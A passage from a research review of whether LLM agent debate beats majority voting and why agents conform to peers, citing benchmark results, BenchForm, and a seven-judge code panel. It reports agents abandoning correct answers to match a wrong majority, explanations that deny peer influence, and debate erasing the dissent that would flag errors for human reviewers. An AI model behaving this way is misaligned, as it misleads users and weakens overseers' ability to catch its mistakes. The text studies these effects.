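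The result depends on how the agents are connected, because it requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This is true of identical agents that all read one another, but Choi and colleagues show that it can fail for three agents in a line. Each begins with one ball for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and only an agent at one end answers correctly. After a round, their beliefs in the right answer are 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent reads all three, and their average belief of 0.383 is below its own 0.4, so its belief will tend to fall. The condition can also fail for four agents in a ring. If agents have different abilities, their individual beliefs can drift too, but their pooled belief stays the same on average if they all read one another and hold their beliefs with equal weight.

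For claim verification, the theorem's more doubtful assumption is that agents count answers and ignore reasons. In the model, an agent that points out an overlooked sentence adds one ball to each urn, the same as an agent that gives no reason. The theorem therefore describes debates in which arguments have no effect, and only experiments can show whether real debates are like that.

### Voting against debating on seven benchmarks

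Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, two rounds of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the agents' first answers 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. The vote was the most accurate with both models and used a third as many model calls as the debate.

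Arithmetic questions account for all of Qwen's gap between voting and debate. On those questions, voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Without them, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate, while Llama still scores 2.5 points higher with voting. When the comparison was repeated with three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, debate and voting never differed by more than 1.6 points.

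The researchers also tracked the average agent's accuracy across rounds and describe it as essentially flat, as the theorem predicts. But with Qwen, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic over five rounds. Their "round 1" also seems to come after the agents' first exchange, because Qwen agents working alone scored 81.4% on arithmetic, while the average agent in round 1 scored 54.0%. If so, reading one another's working made these agents much worse at arithmetic, which the theorem also does not predict.

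One of their checks may explain some of the earlier enthusiasm for debate. When they extracted answers to school mathematics problems using Du and colleagues' method, debate beat voting 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told every agent to write its answer in a fixed format, voting won 94.0% to 88.7%. The extraction program had marked correct answers as wrong because it could not parse them, which lowered voting's score more than debate's.

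### Groups of mixed strength

Wynn and colleagues tested groups that the theorem doesn't cover, made up of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the still weaker Mistral-7B. They compared each group's vote before discussion with its vote after two rounds, using 100 questions per task and five runs. The table shows results for four of the ten groups.

| Group | Common sense | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics |
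|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| *GPT-4o-mini alone* | *74.8%* | *82.6%* | *93.2%* |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes are within the margin of error of about two points, but the twelve-point fall is larger than that.

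For a mixed group, the vote is also too easy a baseline. If the strongest model is known, that model alone is a better one. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points from debate on the exam questions but still finished 19 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

Across the tasks, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising agents a payoff for correct answers in the prompt did not reduce these harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

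### Collapses and corrections

A later study found the opposite balance. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) defines a collapse as a correct majority becoming wrong during a debate, and a correction as a wrong majority becoming right. Three copies of one model discussed questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, for three rounds.

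The researchers then compared the result of each debate with the vote taken before the discussion. In 6,525 debates among small open models, keeping the initial vote would have prevented 251 collapses, where discussion turned a right answer into a wrong one, but lost 804 corrections. Discussion thus produced 553 more correct answers, a gain of 8.5 percentage points. Keeping the initial vote would be better only if a collapse were at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction, and it's hard to see why it would be, since both leave the group with a wrong answer. But the initial vote takes three model calls and the full debate takes twelve, so this comparison doesn't show whether debate is better for the same number of calls.

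Whether discussion helps depends on how often the first vote is right. If A is that share, c the chance that a correct majority collapses and k the chance that a wrong one recovers, debate raises accuracy when:

k / c > A / (1 − A)

In one test, GLM-4.6 started with 152 correct majorities and 48 wrong ones, so debate could raise accuracy only if a wrong majority was more than three times as likely to be corrected as a correct one was to collapse. It was only 2.6 times as likely, with 5 of the 48 corrected (10.4%) and 6 of the 152 lost (3.9%), and accuracy fell by half a point. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B started at about 51% and 45% accuracy, so they needed corrections to be only about as likely as collapses. If debate started at 90.5%, the single agent's score on AmbiFC with all the evidence, a correction would have to be 9.5 times as likely as a collapse.

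Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed answers about equally often in these debates, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%, so willingness to revise is not in itself the problem.

Li, Liu and Yuen also separated the effect of reconsidering an answer from the effect of exchanging reasons. In a follow-up with models that reason before answering, some agents debated while others revised privately, receiving the same prompt with only their own previous response. Both groups started from the same first answers. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, debate added 81 correct answers on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and private revision added 55. At medium effort, the gains were 48 and 26. On 1,324 hard mathematics problems, they were 71 and 21. Reconsidering alone therefore accounts for roughly a third to two-thirds of this model's gain from debate.

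Debate scored higher than private revision in all eleven tests of reasoning models, and clearly higher in seven. Some of that lead comes from debate breaking ties, which are common when three agents choose among many options. Across twelve multiple-choice settings, private revision scored 1.4 to 4.8 points below debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties earned the average credit of a random pick among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points below debate to 0.4 points above it.

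### Tests with equal budgets

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026) compares debate with a vote that uses the same number of answers. Three agents using the same small model answered over three rounds, and the control was a vote of nine independent answers from that model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on exam questions and 5.7 on common sense, but it had no advantage over the vote on any task. Corrections outnumbered harmful changes here too, so a debate can improve answers on balance and still be no better than using the same number of calls for a vote. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

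A single agent can also use the budget for one longer attempt. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one agent received ten times the usual output allowance and a prompt to try several approaches and check its work. With this setup, a Qwen model scored 66.7% on hard exam questions using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The single agents stopped long before the limit, so the wording of the prompt may have mattered more than the allowance. The same prompt lowered a Ministral model's score on a set of difficult calculations from 24.7% to 18.7%.

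Other audits mostly agree. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports the result in its title for systems using equal numbers of thinking tokens. *PACE* (2026) summarises a comparison by Ferreira and colleagues of 23 models from eleven vendor families. Debate often tied with or did worse than a majority vote when both could generate the same amount of text. Matching only generated text still favours debate, because the text that agents read isn't counted. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes this point about earlier work on token budgets and also counts peers' messages towards the budget.

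The best-known equal-budget result in favour of debate overstates its advantage. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer unstated attributes of 1,610 products, such as a neckline or a flavour, from a picture and a title. Two agents debating for five rounds reportedly scored 87.9%, against 86.7% for a vote of ten separate answers. However, the 87.9% matches the result of taking the best round for each product category, and nobody could know in advance which round that would be. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two agents score 86.8% after five rounds, which is about two more correct products than the vote.

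A shorter debate, in which two agents exchanged answers once, did better, scoring 87.4% with only four calls. If that result holds for new products, it supports debate better than the headline figure does, but the researchers found this setting by trying several on the same data.

### When an exchange of reasons can help

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, set out in October what a debate must do to beat a vote. At least one agent must start with the right answer while the majority is wrong, which they call recoverable headroom. The debate must then pick out that answer, and it must not spoil too many votes that were already right. Their formula for the gain over a vote is:

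gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions with recoverable headroom, meaning the vote is wrong but a minority of agents start with the right answer, and R is the share of those that debate recovers. N is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of those on which debate finds it. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is the share of those that debate turns wrong. Suppose that out of 100 claims, the vote is right on 70, a minority has the right verdict on 15, and no agent has it on the other 15. If debate recovers six of the outvoted verdicts, finds one that no agent had, and turns four of the vote's right verdicts wrong, it gets three more claims right than the vote does.

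One study compared a vote among 20 answers with debates among four agents on eight sets of questions. Ordinary debate averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for the vote, and 60.1% with OLMo-3-7B, compared with 58.2%. About 2.5 points of debate's 3.2-point lead with Qwen come from one set of 60 moral questions, on which the vote scored 30% and debate 50%. With OLMo, the vote did better on both sets of mathematics problems. Choosing agents with complementary strengths raised the debate averages to 76.2–77.0% for Qwen and 61.5–62.6% for OLMo.

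A separate test by Zhao and colleagues gives evidence against the theorem's assumption that reasons have no effect. They took correct and incorrect reasoning from peers, removed every mention of the answers, and matched the texts in length. Correct reasoning moved both models further towards the right answer than incorrect reasoning did, on both science and general exam questions, so agents like these respond to more than the number of peers who hold each answer. However, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from interaction.

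The instructions given to debaters also matter. Chen, Niu and colleagues compared competitive debate, in which each side tries to win over a judge, with debate that seeks consensus and with their own collaborative form. In the collaborative form, debaters supply what the other has missed, concede correct points, quote evidence that a program checks, and state their confidence. The researchers argue that competition alone does not guarantee an informative debate, because debaters rewarded only for winning may send messages that give the judge no information about the truth. Debaters under pressure to agree drop disagreements that the judge could have used.

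In one of their tasks, which is close to claim verification, the agents look for mistakes in GPT-4's judgements of whether evidence supports a claim. Performance is measured by F2, which penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B debated, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Over ten runs, collaborative debate scored 85.1, consensus-seeking debate 83.4 and competitive debate 63.8, while Llama alone scored 82.3. Averaged over three tasks, collaborative debate also beat a vote of 14 answers from either model, which used about the same number of tokens.

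That is the strongest result for debate at equal cost here, but F2 gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms, which favors a judge that reports mistakes freely. The published scores from a single run with Llama as judge imply that collaborative debate caught 99% of the mistakes and that 64% of its reports were correct, compared with 92% and 66% for Llama alone. F1, which weights the two rates equally, rose only from 76.9 to 77.4. In Ji's test on fixed evidence, the group also differed from the single agent mainly in how readily it accepted a claim.

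### Why the results disagree

The table compares debate with a vote in each study. The last column is in percentage points, and a positive number favours debate.

| Study | Task | Calls for debate | Answers in the vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Seven benchmarks | 15 | 5 | −3.1 with either model |
| Wynn and colleagues | Three benchmarks | 9 | 3 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
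| Li, Liu and Yuen | MMLU-Pro | 12 | 3 | +8.5 |
| *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | Mathematics, exams, common sense | 9 | 9 | No advantage |
| Zhao and colleagues | Eight sets of questions | About 20 | 20 | +3.2 and +1.9 |
| Huang and Caragea | Product attributes | 10 | 10 | +0.1 (+1.2 as reported) |

Debate's largest gain comes from a comparison with only three votes. When a question has many options, three answers often all differ, so none has a majority. Nine or twenty answers make a much stronger baseline. The number of votes can't be the whole explanation, though, since Choi and colleagues found that five votes beat a debate with three times as many calls.

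Their tasks left less to correct, because the first votes were right about three-quarters of the time, while two of the main models in the MMLU-Pro study began near 50%. Better models can also gain less, partly because their first votes contain fewer errors. When gpt-oss-20b moved from low to medium effort, its first votes improved by more than five points and its gain from debate fell from 4.1 points to 2.4. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations of agents with tools and found that several agents did worse than one once a single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold can't be universal, because gpt-oss-20b gained from debate on hard mathematics when it was already scoring 87%.

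The type of task matters as well as its difficulty. Voting works well for arithmetic because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Discussion works better when evidence has been overlooked, since one agent can point it out and the others can check it. Adding more agents to the discussion does not reliably help. Huang and Caragea found that after one exchange of answers, two agents scored 87.4%, three 86.8%, four 85.2% and five 86.2%.

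For claim verification, there is little evidence at equal cost. The error-detection task comes closest, and in the Tribunal study specialised roles improved results no more than asking one judge five times. The detailed equal-budget tests above go no further than GPT-4o and open models with 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Ji used GPT-5.5 on fixed evidence, but compared the group with different single models, not with repeated answers from GPT-5.5. A stronger model may judge its peers' arguments better, but it also gives fewer wrong verdicts for a discussion to correct.

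## Why agents adopt the majority's answer

An agent conforms when it changes its answer towards its peers' answer because they gave it. It is easy to count how often agents change their answers in this direction but harder to show why, since a good argument or a second look at the question can also change an answer. Most experiments on this use exam questions, logic puzzles or computer code, not claims to be checked against evidence.

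### Scripted peers and live debates

The simplest test follows Asch's design. A model answers a question alone, then is asked again and shown the answers of other participants, who all give the same wrong one. The experimenter invents these participants and writes their answers in advance, usually just an option letter with no reason, and so controls how many there are, whether they agree and whether they are right. To the model, a scripted peer is no different from a live one, because both appear as text in its prompt.

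In a live debate, an agent's peers are models that make their own mistakes, so what the agent reads varies from question to question. Scripted tests probably present unanimous wrong majorities far more often than real groups produce them, so only live debates can show how often agents conform in practice. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) ran live debates on logic puzzles. With every model, agents that started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time, but majority pressure made agents less likely to correct mistakes on their own.

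### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Six scripted peers answer before the model does, except in the first of five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: all the peers give the correct answer.
- Wrong Guidance: all the peers give the same wrong answer.
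- Trust: the peers answer five earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the last one.
- Doubt: the peers answer five earlier questions wrongly, then give the correct answer to the last one.

Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were correct. For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is:

CR = questions right alone but wrong with peers / questions right alone

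The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after an intervention. The table gives this rate for the largest model in each of five series.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
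| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

The Doubt column has the highest average, but it seems to measure distrust of peers with a bad record. It doesn't measure conformity in the usual sense, because the peers' last answer is correct in that protocol, so a model that gets the question wrong has gone against the majority. Wrong Guidance is the protocol closest to Asch's experiment, and in it the models gave up about a quarter of their correct answers.

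Larger models were better at following peers selectively. Qwen2-7B adopted its peers' answers almost regardless of whether they were right. It corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers when its peers were right and abandoned 95.3% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% and abandoned 28.9%.

Weng and colleagues also asked two models to explain 514 answers that had changed in the direction the protocol pushed them. Llama3-70B's explanations acknowledged the other agents' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260. Some of the denials may be accurate, because BenchForm counts any wrong answer as conformity, even one that no peer gave, and has no condition in which the model answers a second time without seeing its peers' answers.

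### Misleading and correcting

Conformity does no harm if the majority is right, so Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, also measured the beneficial revision rate, the share of initially wrong answers that become correct. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using six scripted peers who gave no reasons. Harmful revisions rose from 15.6% when the peers' opinions were mixed to 62.9% when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, while beneficial revisions rose only from 32.7% to 51.5% when they unanimously gave the correct one.

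The mixed group exaggerates this contrast because the correct answer was already its most popular. Three members gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making the group unanimously correct therefore added three votes to the leading answer, while making it unanimously wrong replaced that answer. Comparing the two unanimous groups gives a smaller gap, 62.9% against 51.5%, and the models differ widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed both groups almost every time (95.5% and 98.2%), and Gemma-2-9B seldom followed either (18.4% and 5.0%). Qu and colleagues point out that questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder.

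In another condition, all six peers said they weren't sure. The models still changed 25.3% of their answers, although there was no majority answer to follow.

### Peers of the model's own kind

In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (September 2026), Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani tested whether a model's conformity depends on who makes up the majority. They used twelve open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and nine tasks, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines made of typed characters to solving logic puzzles. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly alone. Seven scripted peers then named the same wrong option, and an answer counted as conformity only if the model chose that option.

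The prompt assigned the model to a group in one sentence and labeled each peer's answer with that peer's group. Some groupings were arbitrary ("Group Blue" and "Group Green"), while others separated AI assistants from humans, or the model's own family from GPT models.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
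| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

With no mention of groups, the rate was 13.3%. Models followed peers labelled as their own family slightly more than unlabelled peers, and followed peers labelled as other groups much less. Only the group labels changed between columns, not the questions or the peers' answers, so this is better evidence of social influence than a raw count of changed answers. The increase for the model's own family and the decrease for humans were not statistically significant. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may take unlabelled participants to be human, in which case the human label adds no information.

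The effects are smaller in agents than in people. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, participants followed a wrong majority 32% of the time when there were no groups, 58% when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to another.

Dissent also helped less than in Asch's experiments, where one other person answering correctly sharply reduced conformity. Here, one correct peer without a group label made no difference on average (14.1% conformity with the peer, 13.3% without), though the four largest models conformed slightly less. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group and the correct peer was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.4%, so the model was more likely to be wrong than if no one had objected.

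In all these tests, the models had to answer with a single letter. When they could reason before answering, conformity without group labels fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed to its peers, but mainly when their answer was close to its own. Answers far from the model's own had a negligible effect, and ten peers often had no more influence than five. An agent checking a claim might therefore be easier to move from "refuted" to "neutral" than from "refuted" to "supported", though the experiment did not involve verdicts on claims.

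### Changes that need no peers

The test with unsure peers suggests that some apparent conformity is just instability. To measure how much, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. The agents disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those questions, every agent answered again under three separate conditions, each starting from its original answer:

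1. It reconsidered the question without seeing anyone else's answer.
2. It saw the other agents' answers.
3. It saw their answers and their reasons.

This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Hao and colleagues call a change of answer in the first condition "instability". They call it "strict conformity" if an agent kept its answer in the first condition but adopted a peer's answer in the second, since the agent had only labels to follow. If an agent kept its answer in both conditions but adopted a peer's answer in the third, the reasons appear to have persuaded it.

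| Category | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Following labels | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Persuasion by reasons | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% | | | |
| No change in any condition | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |

If every change after agents saw their peers' answers counted as conformity, the rate would be 46.9%. With the control, agents followed labels in 18.5% of all pairs, or 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs that were stable on a second look.

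The second look also produced the largest net gain, correcting 275 more answers than it made wrong. Following labels corrected 54 more than it made wrong, while persuasion by reasons made 20 more wrong than it corrected. Over all 4,900 questions, the group's majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents reconsidered alone or read one another's reasons, but reading the reasons took 57% more tokens.

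Agents were most likely to conform when no other agent shared their answer. Among stable agents with a correct answer that none of their four peers shared, 68.4% switched to a peer's wrong answer after seeing only the peers' answers, and 95.9% switched when they also saw the reasons. When three peers shared the correct answer, about 6% switched in either condition.

Instability is hard to separate from conformity here because each agent reconsidered alone only once, and an agent that kept its answer then might have changed it on another try. The wording of the request also affects how often answers change. On a different exam, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider".

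The shares also vary widely between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing peers' answers lowered Qwen3-Plus's rate to 47.8%. The published counts imply that about 22% of stable pairs followed labels with DeepSeek and about 39% with Qwen.

### Seven judges and one round of debate

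Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, applied similar controls to a whole panel. Seven models from seven providers, including Claude Haiku, Qwen3-max and GPT-4o-mini, judged whether 600 short programs were correct. A full set of tests determined whether each program was actually correct. The models first voted independently. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six models' anonymous verdicts in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again.

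The table covers the 291 programs on which all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round.

| | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Majority correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Verdicts changed in the round | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Votes split four to three | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and the vote was unanimous on 8 of them. One round removed nearly all the disagreement, but after three rounds the majority was still wrong about 22 programs, all unanimously. The debate left the panel with almost the same errors but removed the dissent that had marked two-thirds of them as doubtful.

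On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 260 of 270 changed verdicts moved towards the majority that the judge had just seen. This looks like conformity on a large scale. Shu then repeated the first round with parts of the debate removed, and compared the results on 280 programs. (The last two percentages of unanimous votes follow from the published shares.)

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous votes | Share of the full rise |
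|---|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% | – |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement formed even when the judges saw nothing from one another. Shu doesn't establish why. Perhaps many of the dissenting first verdicts were slips that the judges noticed when they looked again. Showing them one another's real verdicts brought the panel closer to unanimity, and including the reasons added another 4.3 points.

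Judges also followed random verdicts, which carried no information about the program. Each fake verdict was "correct" with a probability of 0.82 whatever the program, the same rate at which the judges had given that verdict. When judges changed their verdicts, 89.5% of the changes were towards the fake majority. Some of that is probably coincidence, since most of the programs were correct. But the panel was less unanimous after seeing random verdicts than after a second look alone, so the random verdicts apparently led some judges to a different verdict from the one they would otherwise have reached.

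The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in all four conditions. Peers therefore had little effect on how many verdicts changed, but they did affect the direction of the changes. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug switched to the majority's verdict, citing that verdict rather than anything in the code.

### Why a lost margin disables a later check

The vote margin measures how close a decision is. If s of seven judges vote one way, the margin is:

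m = |2s − 7|

A vote of four to three has a margin of 1, and a unanimous vote has a margin of 7. Replacing one judge's vote can change the decision only if the margin is 1.

Suppose seven agents check the claim that cyclists may ride across a bridge, and they vote four to three for "supported". A program then looks up the bridge's rules, finds a ban, and replaces one agent's vote with "refuted". If that agent had voted "supported", the result becomes four to three for "refuted", which is correct. But if the agents debate first and two of the three dissenters give in, the vote is six to one for "supported". The program can then at best change it to five to two, so the result stays wrong even though the check is just as accurate.

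Shu tested this by running each program on a fifth of its tests and replacing each judge's vote in turn with the result. Of the 2,037 replacements, eight changed the panel's decision before the debate, always for the better, but none did after any round of debate. The lost benefit was small because the eight changes involved only two programs.

Losing close votes as a warning of likely error may matter more. In the first vote on all 600 programs, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the margin was 1 and 85.5% of the time otherwise, so a system could use the margin to decide which verdicts to send to a person. If the panel is unanimous but wrong after the debate, a reviewer with the power to overrule it could still correct the error, but the votes would no longer help find it.

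### The limits of the panel study

These figures come from code, which either passes its tests or doesn't. Claims can have a third verdict, and a judge can quote a sentence of evidence that settles the verdict, so reasons might have more effect when agents check claims. Similarly, in a smaller test on mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and unanimous errors rose from 1 to 7.

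Shu dropped a program from all later rounds once any judge's response was unreadable. This removed 309 of the 600 programs, including many of the most disputed. Of the programs dropped in the first round, 31.1% had begun with a one-vote margin, compared with 3.7% of those that remained, so the results come mostly from easy cases. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the first 277 removals. When Shu left it out, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%.

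The short excerpts are a more serious problem for any conclusion about persuasion. Judges saw only the first 400 characters of each peer's reasoning, which may have cut off the decisive point, so the 4.3-point effect attributed to reasons could be too low. The effect could also come from the prompt being longer, because Shu did not test irrelevant reasons of the same length.

### Tracing who convinced whom

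In *Who Convinced Whom?* (October 2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues examined when and how a peer's message takes effect. They tested three open models, each with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Three copies of the same model debated each question. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses.

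For each answer that changed, the researchers returned to the point just before the agent wrote its reasoning and made it answer immediately. After reading peers' responses, Qwen3.5-9B already gave its eventual new answer in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% in the control. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. In many cases, the agent had therefore settled on the new answer before it began to explain it. A transcript that shows an agent reasoning its way to the majority's answer is weak evidence that the reasoning caused the change.

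The reasons in the peer's message still mattered. Batra and colleagues measured how much a message shifts the odds of the peer's answer against the agent's own. With Qwen, a bare answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and reasons without the final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. This seems to conflict with the small effect of reasons that Shu found, but the models, the tasks and the length of the reasons all differed. The reasoning may also have given away the answer even without its last line, which Zhao and colleagues prevented in their own test of peers' reasoning.

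The supposed source of a message also had a large effect. When a peer's text was labelled as the agent's own earlier response, the odds that the agent chose that text's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference. In all three models, a good track record raised a peer's influence more than the title of professor did.

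At the level of the group, the debates repeated Shu's pattern. Accuracy was at most 1.2 points higher than with the initial vote, while unanimous errors were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control. When a group moved from a two-to-one split to unanimity, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The researchers expressed the loss of independence as an effective number of voters:

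n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

ρ is the correlation between agents in whether they are right. Three agents count as three voters if they are right or wrong independently (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions the agents initially disagreed on, three agents counted as between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, and between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone.

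An agent that gives in may still keep some trace of its earlier view. *Silent Dissent* (2026), another October study, examines models' internal states and reports that agents still represent their original premise after yielding to a unanimous majority.

### When following the majority is reasonable

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which people go along with others to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) designed tasks to separate the two. Up to five of the six models they tested showed both.

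Informational conformity can be entirely rational. Suppose an agent and three peers are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are two possible verdicts. If all three peers disagree with the agent, one of their votes cancels the agent's own and two remain. The odds that the peers are right are (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%, so the agent should switch. But if the three peers copied one another, they count as one vote, and the odds are even. Agents can copy one another during a debate, so the number of peers who agree is much better evidence before the debate than after it.

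Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, compared nine models with this kind of calculation. Each model received one clue of its own and the opinions of one to three advisers, all with a stated accuracy. When that accuracy was 67% or 70%, the models underweighted both kinds of evidence. When it was 55%, they gave the advisers more than one and a half times the proper weight and their own clue about four-fifths of its proper weight.

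In practice, an agent doesn't know how accurate it is on a particular question. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that changing an answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so to recognise harmful changes, an agent has to recognise which of its own answers were correct. Models do this imperfectly. The best available signals ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

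A group's final answer therefore depends largely on its agents' initial answers. In Hu's experiments with small open models, groups usually converged on the truth if most agents began right, and on an error if most began wrong. The turning point was when about 36% to 39% of agents were initially correct. It can be below half when the wrong answers are split among several options.

This arithmetic does not apply directly when each agent holds different evidence. In the Ray Donovan example, the five neutral verdicts are no evidence against the one verdict of "refuted".

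## How irrelevant and neutral text changes verdicts

Some of the text that a debate adds to an agent's prompt has no bearing on whether the claim is true. An agent that changes its verdict after a debate may have followed an argument or a majority, or just reacted to the extra text. Irrelevant persuasion is a change of verdict caused by text that gives no reason to change it. To measure it, researchers have to insert clearly irrelevant text and check whether verdicts change.

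Suppose an agent correctly judges that the claim "Cyclists may ride across Tarn Bridge" is refuted, because signs tell cyclists to dismount. The table lists what the agent might read before it answers again.

| Kind of text | Example | Does it give a reason to change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral reminder | "Please read the claim carefully" | No |
| Filler | A sentence about procedure, repeated to a set length | No |
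| Bare assertion | "The answer is 'supported'" | Only if the source is likely to know |
| Reasoning about another problem | An argument about a museum's opening hours | No |
| Neutral evidence | The bridge opened in 1934 | Not here, but sometimes |

Neutral evidence needs separate treatment from irrelevant text because it is on the claim's topic. If an agent answers "supported" from memory to a claim about cycling on a bridge, then reads a long article about the bridge that never mentions cycling, it has good reason to be less sure, and "neutral" may be the right verdict on that evidence. But changing from "neutral" to "supported" because of a sentence about the bridge's opening date is always a mistake.

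### A wrong answer with no speaker

The scripted peers in most conformity experiments combine a group of speakers with a repeated wrong answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by deleting the speakers and keeping the answer. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, including science exams, common misconceptions and logic puzzles. Each trial had three steps:

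1. The model reads a question, and the researchers record the probability that it gives to each option. The most probable option counts as its first answer.
2. The researchers add that answer to the prompt, followed by a short block of text. In the main test, the block has six lines that all name the same wrong option, the one that the model had found most plausible.
3. The model answers the question again, and the researchers record the probabilities a second time.

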